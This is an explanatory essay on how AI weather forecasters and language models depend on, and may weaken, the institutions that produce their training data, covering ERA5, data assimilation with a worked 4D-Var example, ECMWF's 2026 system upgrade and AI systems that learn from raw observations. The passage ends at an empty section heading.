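# When AI systems erode the institutions that produce their training signal

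## How can an AI system weaken the source it learns from?

Some AI systems learn from records that a public agency, a profession or a community of volunteers keeps producing, and the success of those systems can cause the producer to lose users, money or staff. Weather forecasting is the clearest case. Since the 1950s weather services have relied on numerical weather prediction, in which a supercomputer uses the physical equations of the atmosphere to calculate future weather from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. Since 2022 AI systems trained on records of past weather have done much of the same job in minutes, often more accurately. Most of the leading ones learned from ERA5, a reanalysis (a record of past weather made by running one fixed physics-based system over decades of observations) produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental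 body. ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* describes ERA5 as the field's "default training corpus". AI forecasters that are very cheap to run now compete with the expensive physics-based systems whose output they learned from. If governments decide they can do without those systems, the next AI forecasters may have nothing as good to learn from.

A *training signal* is the data, labels or scores from which an AI system learns what a correct output is. For example, an AI weather forecaster predicts Tuesday's atmosphere from Monday's, then adjusts itself according to how far its prediction was from the record of Tuesday, which is its training signal. A language model's training signal is mostly text that people wrote, because the model learns by predicting the next word and comparing its prediction with the real one.

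*Ground truth* is the best available record of what is true, though it can contain errors. Developers use it both to train a model and to check it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored AI and physics-based forecasts against ERA5, the usual ground truth. Because the AI models had also trained on ERA5, which might have favoured them, the study scored the forecasts again against the analyses that ECMWF makes for its daily forecasts (an analysis is an estimate of the atmosphere at a given moment, from which a forecast starts). The results broadly agreed. But ERA5 and the ECMWF analyses both come from a physics-based model fed with patchy measurements, and both contain errors.

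A *source institution* is an agency, community, profession or business that produces a training signal, such as ECMWF or the volunteers who write Wikipedia.

### Four links

A source institution can lose out to AI without any harm to AI. For the loss to come back around, four things have to be true together:

- The AI system still needs the source.
- It draws users, money or skilled people away from the source.
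- The source produces less, or worse, as a result.
- Later AI systems suffer for it.

Where all four hold, the AI system has a *self-undermining dependence*: its success weakens a source it still needs.

The chain is demanding because all four links must hold. If each link has a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the links before it hold, the chance of the whole chain is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. The 70 percent is invented, but it illustrates how much less likely the whole chain can be than any one link. Readers can easily mistake a vivid story about one link for evidence of all four, so the fair way to judge a case is by how many links someone has shown.

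AI weather models' dependence on traditional forecasting systems is well documented. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that current AI systems "still largely rely on initialisation and training data from traditional models". Initialisation gives a model its starting state, which comes from data assimilation, a procedure that combines fresh observations with a short model forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. *HealDA* (2026), a study of end-to-end AI forecasting, finds the best-known AI forecasters "highly dependent" on that procedure. The US weather agency NOAA now runs its own AI models, and Kleist, a NOAA official quoted by TechSpot, attributes much of their gain in skill to training on analyses that came mainly from the older numerical systems. A meteorologist interviewed for *Regimes of Scale in AI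 Meteorology* (Martin and Lin, 2026) called this "a model training a model".

A model that has already learned from ERA5 keeps what it learned even if nobody ever extends the record, so the harm to training would not appear until the next model. But today's AI forecasting models also need a new starting state for every forecast, so if data assimilation stopped, their forecasts would suffer the same day.

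Evidence that AI draws resources away is thinner. In NOAA's announcement of its AI models, the agency's administrator promises forecasts "at a lower cost through drastically reduced computational expenses". TechSpot reports the agency's estimate that the models use 91 to 99 percent less computing power than conventional ones, excluding training. Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the Future*, an article for the World Meteorological Organization, expect weather services that build their own AI to face growing competition from big technology companies for the same specialists. Funders therefore have a reason to move money, and specialists have a reason to change jobs. A finance ministry could use the lower cost of AI forecasts to argue for cutting the physics-based system, but that doesn't show that any ministry has made such a cut.

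An AI system could also strengthen the source it learns from. Bauer (2024), in *What if?*, calls analyses and reanalyses "the new currency" for training and thinks this puts the centres that make them in a powerful position. In his scenario, AI takes over the urgent daily forecasts, while physics-based models continue to produce scientific insight and reference data, and much of the computing effort shifts to that work. The AI's success would then free up resources for its source. Whether it does so depends on what governments do with the savings.

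### The paradox of reuse

People noticed this pattern at Wikipedia well before they noticed it in weather. In 2012 Google introduced the technology behind the panels of facts beside its search results, and many of those panels carried text from Wikipedia. A searcher who found the answer in the panel had little reason to click through to the article. Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at Wikipedia's non-profit operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, introduced the "paradox of reuse" in a 2015 talk, *The Sum of All Human Knowledge in the Age of Machines*. The paradox is that Wikipedia's content improves other technologies, and the better they get, the less people need to visit Wikipedia.

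Visits matter because Wikipedia's editors come from its readers, and because donation banners on its pages brought in almost 60 percent of its revenue at the time. Some observers feared a "death spiral" in which fewer visits would lead to fewer edits and donations, then worse articles, and eventually worse panels on Google.

McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017) tested part of this in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*. They built a browser extension that deleted Wikipedia material from Google's results pages, and 22 people from a university community used it for two to three weeks without knowing what it did. The extension chose at random how much to delete at the start of each search session. People clicked on a result 26.1 percent of the time when Wikipedia links stayed on the page and 14.0 percent of the time when the extension removed them. The difference was only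 marginally significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants (p = 0.065). Google in turn supplied 84.5 percent of the 298 visits to Wikipedia that the extension logged.

This first study was inconclusive about the panels themselves, so the researchers gave a set of search tasks to 224 online workers. When the Wikipedia-based panels were present, 11.1 percent of searches led to a visit to Wikipedia, compared with 20.5 percent when they were removed. The panels therefore cut visits to Wikipedia from those searches by nearly half. They also obscured where the facts came from. When panels were present, 52 percent of answers about the source of the information named Google, compared with 9 percent when they were not.

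Of the four links in the chain, this is good evidence only that Google needed Wikipedia and drew readers away from it. It doesn't test the rest, since a twenty-minute task can't show whether fewer clicks today mean fewer editors in five years. The Wikimedia Foundation's own figures from August 2015, which had limitations too, also showed a slight rise in the share of its traffic coming from Google.

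ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. Two days later, Vincent argued in *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition* that chatbots would bring the problem back in a more extreme form, because they offered fewer links than search engines and drew on many sites besides Wikipedia. He warned that if people stopped visiting the places where they used to write for one another, "there will be no dataset for the next model".

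In Vincent's example, of every hundred people who search for the answer to a programming question, perhaps one goes on to contribute to the site that has it. If a chatbot satisfies all hundred, the site could lose that contributor. But Vincent also cites a rough 2011 estimate that 99.98 percent of Wikipedia's readers never edit. If nearly all the people who switch to chatbots are from that group, a site could lose many readers and hardly any writers. McMahon and colleagues thought it unlikely that the heaviest editors reach most of the pages they edit through Google, but suspected that Google may have brought them to Wikipedia in the first place. The damage therefore depends on how many of the people who leave are editors or would have become editors, which traffic figures alone can't show.

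In 2023 researchers began to measure how language models affect public knowledge, often by studying Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. By 2026 such sites were losing visitors but the models were still improving, which was awkward for anyone who had warned that models would suffer from weakening their sources. In *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, Vincent and Pham (2026) ask whether those warnings were false alarms. They suggest that it may be too soon to see the harm, and that contributions may have moved. Programmers who once posted fixes in public now work them out with coding agents, and the records of those sessions, often richer than forum posts, can end up on an AI company's servers and in its next training set. Vincent and Pham call this a "quasi-enclosure". The public still benefits through cheap access to the models, but the companies could raise the price or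 withdraw access at any time.

Whether or not they are right, the public loses an open archive. If they are, the companies have found a partial substitute for the websites, and the first link (that AI still needs the source) is weaker than it was in 2022.

Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) describes Wikipedia's relationships with search engines and AI as "knowledge loops". The loop with search engines benefited both sides at first but has since fallen apart, and the newer loop with AI involves "a broken social contract".

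### How a training signal fails

A source can fail its users by producing less data, which is the most obvious kind of failure and the easiest to measure. For example, if programmers stop posting questions, the public collection of worked answers stops growing.

A signal can also go out of date without shrinking. Vincent and Pham separate the stable part of a dataset, such as English grammar, from the part that changes. A model can rely on an old archive for grammar more or less indefinitely, but not for a software library whose commands changed last month if nobody has written about the new ones.

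Model output can also contaminate the source. For example, a volunteer encyclopaedia may accept articles that a chatbot drafted, and the next chatbot trains on them as if people had written them. Repeated over generations of models, this can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or variety in models that learn from other models' output. Anyone who tracks only the volume of text will miss the problem because the source keeps growing.

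The hardest failure to notice is the loss of any means of checking the data. Satellites measure air temperature and humidity only indirectly, and Martin and Lin report that satellite readings often need intense calibration against weather balloons and surface stations. If the balloon launches stopped, satellite data would keep arriving, as plentiful and fresh as before, but it would be much harder to tell whether the readings had drifted. Some of this doubt already exists. One researcher in their study said that satellite data usually serves as the verification data, then asked, "But like, is it?"

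### Displacement, and decline from other causes

Many producers shrink because of a new technology without the technology getting worse as a result. Electronic calculators put human computers, the people who did arithmetic for a living, out of work, and the calculators went on giving correct answers. In this kind of *ordinary displacement*, people may suffer, but the new system no longer needs the old producer, so losing that producer doesn't harm the system. Vincent and Pham describe a similar "good riddance" view of Stack Overflow, which holds that coding agents are excellent, so the forums can wither. Whether that view is right depends on what would happen to the next version of the AI system if the old producer closed tomorrow.

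The answer could change for weather, because Dueben and colleagues consider it an open question whether observations alone contain enough information for AI to compete without the physics-based systems. If they do, replacing those systems might be ordinary displacement, although data assimilation also checks the quality of observations and corrects their biases, which something else would then have to do. AI would still need the satellites, balloons and ground stations.

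A source can also decline for reasons unrelated to AI. The NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Options for framing NOAA weather and water modeling as a foundational component* (2026) attributes a loss of modelling expertise at the agency and across the US research community to recent federal budget cuts. It adds that federal agencies have been slow to adopt AI models, so AI's success is a less likely cause. The OECD's *AI Weather Forecasts at Risk Due to US Data Cuts* (2026) reports expert warnings that the Trump administration's cuts to weather and climate data collection could make NOAA's AI forecasts less reliable.

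A source that AI systems depend on may also decline for reasons unrelated to AI. Later AI systems may well suffer, and the damage to weather forecasts could be just as bad as if AI had caused the decline. But AI would not be undermining itself, and a levy on AI companies, for example, would not address the cause. In practice, a government that wants to cut a weather service for its own reasons may cite cheap AI forecasts as justification, and an outsider would then struggle to say how much of the cut was due to AI.

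## Why do AI weather forecasters still need physics-based systems?

How much a cut to a weather service harms AI forecasts depends on what they use from that service, which is mostly maps of the atmosphere. An AI forecaster needs a complete map, with the temperature, wind and humidity at every point of a global grid. Instruments alone can't supply one, because weather stations and balloons leave most of the ocean uncovered and satellites measure temperature only indirectly. Physics-based systems turn these scattered readings into a complete map.

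### Making a reanalysis

A numerical weather prediction model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates, in short time steps, how air, heat and moisture move between them. Anything smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud, has to be approximated. Smaller boxes help, but Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* that doubling the horizontal resolution takes roughly eight times the computing power.

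Data assimilation supplies the model's starting state, and a reanalysis applies the same procedure to the past. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, describe the cycle behind ERA5, which runs in 12-hour windows:

1. The system gathers the observations from one window, say 9:00 to 21:00, and throws out readings from sources with a known fault.
2. It takes a short forecast, which started from the previous analysis, as its first guess of the atmosphere during that window.
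3. It works out what each instrument would have measured if the first guess were right, and compares that with the actual reading.
4. It adjusts the first guess to fit the readings better, allowing for the likely errors in both. The adjusted state is the new analysis.
5. It runs another short forecast from the new analysis, and that forecast becomes the first guess for the next window.

ECMWF has repeated this for every day from 1940 onwards to build an hourly record on a 31 km grid. The early years are based on much less evidence than the recent ones. *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF* (Bell, 2026) reports about 17,000 observations a day in 1940 and 26 million in 2021.

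ECMWF also keeps the analyses it made for its daily forecasts, but they have drawbacks as a long-term record. Bell points out that ECMWF changes its forecasting model once or twice a year, and each change can leave a jump in the record that looks like a change in the weather. The older analyses are also coarse (the grid was about 100 km in 1985), and there are none from before August 1979. So for ERA5, ECMWF ran the 2016 version of its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), over the whole period.

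### Weighing a forecast against an observation

The adjustment in step 4 uses a method called 4D-Var, short for four-dimensional variational assimilation (the fourth dimension is time). It searches for the state of the atmosphere with the lowest "cost", which is a measure of misfit. Farchi, Bocquet and colleagues (2024), in *Online model error correction with neural networks*, give the standard cost function, which written out in full is:

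J(x) = ½ (x − xᵇ)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − xᵇ) + ½ Σₖ (yₖ − Hₖ(Mₖ(x)))ᵀ Rₖ⁻¹ (yₖ − Hₖ(Mₖ(x)))

- J is the cost.
- x is a candidate for the state of the atmosphere at the start of the window. It is one very long list of temperatures, winds and other values at every grid point.
- xᵇ is the first guess, also called the background.
- B describes the errors to expect in the first guess: how big they are, and how an error in one place or variable tends to go with errors in others.
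- yₖ is the set of observations at time k, and Σₖ adds up the misfits over all the times in the window.
- Mₖ is the physics-based model, which carries x forward from the start of the window to time k.
- Hₖ converts the model's atmosphere into what the instruments would have measured, such as the radiation reaching a satellite.
- Rₖ describes the errors to expect in the observations.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product comes out as a single number. ⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing, so a misfit counts for less where large errors are likely. The halves only make the calculus tidier.

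The formula penalizes departures from the forecast in its first part and from the observations in its second. The analysis is the estimate with the smallest total penalty.

The matrices become ordinary numbers if there is only one temperature to estimate and one thermometer, read at the start of the window. Suppose the forecast is 10°C with an error variance of 1 (so it is typically off by about 1 degree), and the thermometer reads 12°C with an error variance of 4 (typically off by about 2 degrees). Then:

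J(x) = ½ (x − 10)² / 1 + ½ (x − 12)² / 4

The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, so (x − 10) + (x − 12)/4 = 0 and x = 10.4. As a check, the cost is 0.5 at 10°C, 2 at 12°C and 0.4 at 10.4°C. A formula in ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives the same answer faster. It moves the analysis from the forecast towards the observation by a fraction of the gap equal to the forecast's share of the total variance. Here that share is 1/(1 + 4), so the analysis moves a fifth of the 2-degree gap.

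The error variance of the analysis is 1/(1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8, lower than that of either the forecast or the thermometer. Even a poor thermometer improves a good forecast if their errors are independent and the estimated variances are about right.

In this example the analysis is four-fifths forecast. Where there are no observations, and none nearby for B to spread information from, the second part of the formula is zero and the analysis equals the forecast. The physics-based model both produced xᵇ and is Mₖ, so every value in ERA5 is partly model output.

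The model's mistakes therefore also get into the record. If the forecast in the example were always 1 degree too cold, the analysis would be 0.8 degrees too cold, however many times the cycle ran. Farchi and colleagues say that the biases in reanalyses come mainly from the physics-based model. Bell describes a case from the lower stratosphere, where the ERA5 model is too cold. ERA5 automatically corrects for faulty satellite instruments, partly by comparing their measurements with the model. From 2000, new settings allowed only smaller corrections to the first guess, and there were too few trusted measurements at that height to counter the model's cold bias. The correction scheme then treated some of the model's error as satellite error. The resulting bias was about 0.4 degrees, and ECMWF issued a corrected version, ERA5.1, for the years 2000 to 2006.

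Early AI forecasters weren't good enough to take the place of Mₖ. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) examined Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei. Its grid points are about 28 km apart, but its forecasts were so smooth that their effective resolution was closer to 500 to 700 km. Its winds also drifted away from the balance with pressure that the laws of physics maintain. In 2024, Farchi and colleagues judged the existing AI models to be far from suitable for assimilation.

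### Training, fine-tuning and starting conditions

AI forecasters depend on this machinery at several separate points, and they could lose one without losing the others.

AI weather forecasters need physics-based systems first for their training data. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists ten AI models, including Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). All ten learned mainly from ERA5, a record of past weather made by combining observations with a physics-based model. Their training data covered about 40 years, starting in 1979 or 1980 and ending between 2015 and 2020. Raw observations would be much harder to learn from because they are patchy, often indirect and not on a regular grid, although the first models that forecast directly from them have begun to appear.

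Developers then fine-tune many models, giving them a shorter second round of training on newer data, because ERA5 differs from the analyses that start today's forecasts. ERA5 comes from the 2016 version of the IFS on a 31 km grid, while today's analyses come from a newer version on a much finer grid. ECMWF, for example, fine-tuned AIFS v1.1 on its daily analyses from January 2016 to January 2023. NOAA built its main AI model by fine-tuning GraphCast on the agency's own analyses.

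Recent training data seems to matter. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) steered a physics-based forecast with two versions of AIFS, one fine-tuned on data from 2016–2020 and the other on data from 2016–2023. The three extra years improved the forecasts by up to 10 percent, particularly in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. Some of that gain may have come from having more data rather than newer data, and the experiment couldn't separate the two. Even with the version trained on less data, the steered forecast beat the unsteered physics-based one.

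Finally, an AI forecaster needs an analysis every time it runs. Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, call this "a fundamental limitation" of their model and most others. They also found a way to separate the value of good training data from that of a good starting analysis.

The AI model Nested-EAGLE learned from NOAA's detailed regional analyses over the contiguous United States and from its coarser global analyses everywhere else. A comparison model learned from the global analyses alone. Near the ground, the regional analyses were 30 to 48 percent more accurate than the global ones, and learning from them improved the forecasts. Over the United States, Nested-EAGLE's temperature forecasts for 90 hours ahead were about as accurate as the comparison model's for 24 hours ahead. Over Europe, where both models had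 learned from the same global analyses, their forecasts did not differ significantly.

Then Smith and colleagues swapped the starting conditions. Starting from the coarser analysis, Nested-EAGLE recovered its usual accuracy for wind within the first six-hour step, and for temperature soon after. The comparison model lost the benefit of the better start almost immediately. So Nested-EAGLE's advantage had come from its training data, and it had learned to correct some of the errors in a coarser analysis. But both analyses came from a working data assimilation system. The experiment shows that an AI model can cope with a somewhat worse analysis, but it doesn't test whether the model can cope with none.

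### Testing a model on the record it learned from

Developers often test a model against the same record it learned from. Suppose ERA5 puts a mountain valley at 11°C on a day when it was 12°C, because its 31 km grid smooths the terrain and sets the valley floor too high. An AI model that learned from ERA5 forecasts 11°C and gets a perfect score against ERA5. A finer physics-based model that correctly forecasts 12°C is scored as 1°C too warm.

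Testing AI models on years after their training period can reveal whether they have merely memorised the past, but it can't catch an error that ERA5 makes every year, because the same system produced the data for both periods. This limitation applies to *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models that requires every entrant to train on ERA5 for 1979–2014 and reserves 2015–2024 for testing. The project's organisers acknowledge that observations poorly constrain some of what ERA5 contains, including rainfall at the surface and some climate trends.

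The two standard reference datasets, ERA5 and ECMWF's daily analyses, disagree about where and when most of the record temperatures on land in 2022 occurred. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for that year from two Google models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. It counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than anything in ERA5 for that place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. ERA5 contained 622,799 such records and ECMWF's daily analyses contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

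The rankings changed with the dataset used for scoring. Both Google models had been fine-tuned on ECMWF's daily analyses. When scored against those analyses, the better one, WeatherNext 2, forecast the probability of record heat three days ahead 24 percent more accurately than the physics-based ensemble, as measured by the Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened). When scored against ERA5 at the same range, the physics-based ensemble beat both Google models. A version of Google's GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in a test on 2020 data. It did worst of all the models against the daily analyses but clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5.

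Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was still ahead, by 10 percent at 72 hours and 19 percent at 84 hours, so its lead in forecasting record heat was real. At 72 hours, the lead was less than half the one measured against the daily analyses, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because a thermometer measures one spot, while a forecast describes a whole grid cell. The stations also aren't a fully independent check, because ERA5 and the daily analyses both use their readings.

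Not every comparison depends this heavily on the reference. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* reached broadly the same results with either one. But researchers can only find this out by trying a second reference, which some now do routinely. *Beyond the record* (2026), another study of extremes in 2022, repeats its comparison with both. If measurements from outside the assimilation system became scarcer, these checks would be harder to make, and an AI model that shared ERA5's errors would look better than it was.

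### What happened when ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system

In 2026 ECMWF had a chance to see how AI forecasters respond when the physics-based system they depend on changes. It was preparing to replace Cycle 49r1 of that system, the IFS, with Cycle 50r1. The main changes included a new ocean and sea-ice model, a better treatment of heavy showers, and data assimilation that handles the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice together (ECMWF, 2026).

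At the time, ECMWF was running four externally developed AI models twice a day from its own analyses: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora and Nvidia's FourCastNet. It also had AIFS v1.1, which was part of its official service. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) compares forecasts that all five models made from the new analyses with forecasts they made from the old ones, in a trial covering 21 January to 20 March 2026.

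The physics-based forecasts improved, as ECMWF had intended. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet performed about the same as before. GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS v1.1 got worse, GraphCast most of all. For example, its six-day forecasts for the air about 1.5 km up became colder and less accurate over north-eastern Europe and Russia. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues think the new treatment of sea ice may be the reason.

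Their explanation for why a better analysis produced worse forecasts is fine-tuning, which all three of the models that got worse had gone through. Fine-tuning produces the best forecasts, but it ties a model more closely to the analyses it learned from. Suppose the old analyses ran half a degree too warm over Arctic ice. A fine-tuned model could learn to subtract half a degree, and it would keep doing so after an upgrade removed the error.

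The explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't isolate it. That would require comparing the same model with and without fine-tuning, and the trial used five different models over two months. The upper-air scores are also harder to interpret because ECMWF scored each set of forecasts against the analyses those forecasts started from, so the reference changed along with the starting conditions. This change can't account for the whole pattern, because the pattern was similar, though noisier, near the ground, where ECMWF scored both sets against weather stations.

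ECMWF's retraining of AIFS supports this explanation. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that the new analyses had raised the first AIFS version's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20 percent. The AIFS team had data from early prototypes of the new cycle, covering mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to use it. The team first added a final round of training on the prototype data alone, but the model either learned those few months too closely or failed to pick up the new behaviour, depending on the learning rate. Mixing the prototype data with the older analyses worked better. When both versions started from the new analyses, the retrained AIFS v2 forecast more accurately than v1.1.

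The repair wasn't complete. When scored against the analyses, v2's errors in near-surface temperature were up to 30 percent larger in parts of the Arctic than those of v1.1 starting from the old analyses. The new cycle represents snow on sea ice differently, and the prototype data included only one winter month. Chantry and colleagues found the increase less evident when they scored the forecasts against observations, and they plan to use more data for the next version.

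A major upgrade left AIFS in need of retraining, and five months of data was enough to fix most of the problem. This was manageable for ECMWF, which makes both the physics-based system and the AI model and could start retraining before the upgrade went live. It is harder for anyone outside who learns of the change only when the forecasts get worse. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues warn that other organisations with models fine-tuned on ECMWF's analyses can expect similar effects. The episode is strong evidence for the first of the four links, that AI still needs the source. It is not evidence for or against the others, because the source had improved rather than weakened.

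ECMWF stopped running the four outside models when Cycle 50r1 went live on 12 May 2026. The upgrade hardly affected two of them, and ECMWF gave several other reasons for the decision. The models were ageing. Aurora and Pangu-Weather didn't forecast rain or snow, and the groups behind GraphCast and FourCastNet had already replaced them with models that give probabilities. ECMWF considered it perhaps more important that the weather services of Germany, Canada and the United States now publish their own AI forecasts. Anyone who still wants forecasts from the old models can run them on ECMWF's open data.

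### ERA6

The next big change to the training data will come from ERA6, which ECMWF has begun producing to replace ERA5. In *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, Hersbach, Bell and colleagues describe a 14 km grid in place of the 31 km one, so a single ERA5 cell covers about as much ground as five ERA6 cells. ERA6 also includes a moving ocean that exchanges heat and momentum with the air. ERA5 models waves but not the ocean beneath them, and takes its sea temperatures once a day from outside datasets.

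ERA6 will use observations that ERA5 did not, including new ones such as laser measurements of wind from space. Bell also describes the rescue of older data from an infrared instrument that operated on the Nimbus-4 satellite from April 1970 to January 1971. In a trial, adding these data significantly improved the analyses for the Southern Hemisphere and the stratosphere. For key surface and upper-air measurements, ERA6 will have at least 50 percent more reports than ERA5, and more than twice as many for some. It should also have less of the stratospheric bias that led to ERA5.1, because it uses a better model and a form of 4D-Var that accounts for model error.

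Storm Egon is an early example of what the finer ERA6 record can add. The storm crossed the Channel on 12 January 2017 and did about €200 million of damage in France, Belgium and Germany. Instruments near Dieppe measured a peak gust of 40.6 metres per second. ERA5 has 32.7 and ERA6 has 38.7, so the shortfall drops from 7.9 to 1.9. This is only one storm, and ERA6's producers chose it. But an AI model that learned about Egon from ERA5 learned about a much weaker storm, and could not have detected the error from that data.

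AI developers will have to wait for ERA6, the new record. ECMWF is producing it in ten-year blocks that run in parallel, each of which takes a little over a year, and Hersbach and colleagues expect to release the first part, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027. Developers will still need to fine-tune their models, because ERA6 uses Cycle 49r2 of the IFS and ECMWF's daily forecasts have already moved to Cycle 50r1.

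ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) mentions alternatives to ERA5 and ERA6 from the United States, Japan and China, and says that NASA and the China Meteorological Administration are working towards global grids of about 5 km. A developer could switch to one of these alternatives if ECMWF stopped producing its own reanalyses, but all of them come from the same kind of physics-based system.

Much of the improvement in each new reanalysis also comes from work done for another purpose. Bell names faster computers and advances in the IFS, ECMWF's forecasting system, as the largest drivers of progress between generations. ERA5 incorporated ten years of research on that system, and forecasts that start from it stay accurate for up to a day longer than those that start from its predecessor. If governments stopped developing physics-based forecasting because AI did the daily job better, ERA6 would still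 arrive roughly on time. The reanalysis after that would have more rescued observations but no better model to put them into.

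## Can AI forecasters learn from raw observations instead?

A lack of progress in physics-based models would matter much less if AI forecasters could do without them, and there is a good argument that they will. In the ECMWF presentation *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) report that ERA5 used less than 5 percent of the available observations. An AI system that learned directly from instrument data could use the rest, and it wouldn't inherit ERA5's errors. They also cite George Craig's estimate that better starting conditions could extend useful forecasts by four or five days, compared with one or two days from better forecasting models.

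The unused 95 percent is probably less valuable than it sounds, because neighbouring satellite readings often share the same errors. But several groups have built systems that forecast without a physics-based model at run time, though most needed one for training. If ECMWF shut down the IFS, a system trained this way would still work the next day, but its developers would have no new maps of the atmosphere to retrain it on.

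### Systems that learned from ERA5

*HealDA* describes a system of the same name from researchers at Nvidia, NOAA and the non-profit MITRE. HealDA replaces only data assimilation. It takes about 10 million readings from a 24-hour window, including data from satellites, weather balloons, aircraft and buoys, and turns them into a map of the atmosphere with cells about 100 km across. Other AI models then start their forecasts from that map. The researchers trained HealDA on observations from 2000 to 2021, using ERA5's maps as the right answers, and tested it on 2022.

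HealDA makes a map in under a second on one graphics chip. ECMWF needs about an hour on roughly 1,800 computer nodes to make the analyses for its ensemble, but it makes many of them, in much finer detail.

Three AI models that had never trained on HealDA's maps lost about 12 to 24 hours of forecast range when started from those maps instead of from ERA5. At worst, a four-day forecast was only as accurate as a five-day forecast started from ERA5. One of the three, Nvidia's FourCastNet3, also trailed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by less than a day. That gap is small for a system that needs so little compute, but the researchers equate a day of forecast range with a decade of traditional model development.

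Most of the loss comes from errors in the starting map. Weather is chaotic, and forecast errors roughly double each day at first:

E(t) ≈ E(0) × 2ᵗ

E(0) is the error in the starting map and E(t) is the error t days later, so doubling the starting error shortens the useful forecast by about a day. A common test is the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 km up. HealDA's maps typically differed from ERA5 by about 4.8 metres and ECMWF's starting conditions by about 2.7 metres, so HealDA's error was about 1.8 times as large. Since 2^0.84 is about 1.8, the formula predicts a loss of 0.84 days, or 20 hours, which is consistent with the measured gap. The comparison probably understates ECMWF's error, because its analyses and ERA5 come from similar models and share some errors.

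HealDA's maps were more accurate for a year it had trained on than for 2022, a sign that it had partly memorised its training data. Twenty years of data cover only about 7,300 days, which is a small sample of global weather. The researchers think more data is the best remedy, but there were few satellite microwave readings before 2000. They cite another AI model that memorised much less when its training data grew from 10 simulated years to 100. If HealDA's successors got their extra data the same way, they would depend on a physics-based simulator.

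HealDA also takes in some physics-based information through its observations. For example, one satellite product estimates wind by tracking clouds from image to image, and its makers use a short-range forecast to help estimate the clouds' height. When the researchers fine-tuned a version of HealDA without processed data of this kind, its error rose only from 4.8 to 5.0 metres, so removing this dependence would sacrifice little accuracy. The dependence on ERA5 as a training target is more serious, because a system that learns to copy ERA5 can't be expected to become much more accurate than ERA5.

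ERA5 is also useful for scoring forecasts. AI-made maps tend to be smoother than real weather, which makes them easier to match. When the researchers scored humidity forecasts against HealDA's maps instead of ERA5, every system appeared to gain 12 to 24 hours of forecast range, including ECMWF's. They recommend that everyone use the same reference, such as ERA5 or actual observations, rather than one made by an AI system.

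Aardvark Weather, an earlier system, goes all the way from readings to forecasts. According to *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), an encoder turns the observations into a gridded analysis, a processor moves it forward in time, and a decoder converts the result into forecasts for individual weather stations. Aardvark's encoder, like HealDA, learned to imitate ERA5. *HealDA* reports that Aardvark's starting maps were off by about 6.3 metres on the same test, though for a different year and on a coarser grid. Aardvark matched ECMWF's main physics-based forecast only at the longest ranges, where its forecasts were visibly blurred. Blurring improves the average score because it makes large errors rarer.

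Developers can try to overcome ERA5's limits by training on ERA5 and raw observations together. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) reports that a system trained this way produced better analyses than the US global forecasting system for nearly all variables. Its analyses were also better than ERA5 and ECMWF's own analyses near the surface and in the lower atmosphere. The observations corrected some of ERA5's errors, and ERA5 helped keep the analyses physically consistent.

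Penny (2026), head of weather at the company Sofar Ocean, is sceptical of AI systems that produce weather maps directly from observations. *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution* compares them to a 1959 method that interpolated between nearby readings. That method left a smooth blank where it had no data. An AI system may instead fill the gap with a sharp, realistic pattern that resembles past weather but isn't there today, and whose winds don't fit its pressures.

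HealDA's results are some evidence against this. Forecasts started from its maps lost accuracy at about the same rate as forecasts started from ERA5, which would be surprising if the maps were badly out of balance. For most variables, the maps also had too little fine detail rather than too much. But HealDA works at a resolution of 100 km, and a finer map has more room for invented weather.

Penny also cites an experiment that kept the usual assimilation cycle but used AI models to make the short forecasts within it. They all did worse than a fairly coarse physics-based model from NOAA, and only a hybrid of AI and physics kept running for more than 30 days.

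### Training without a reanalysis

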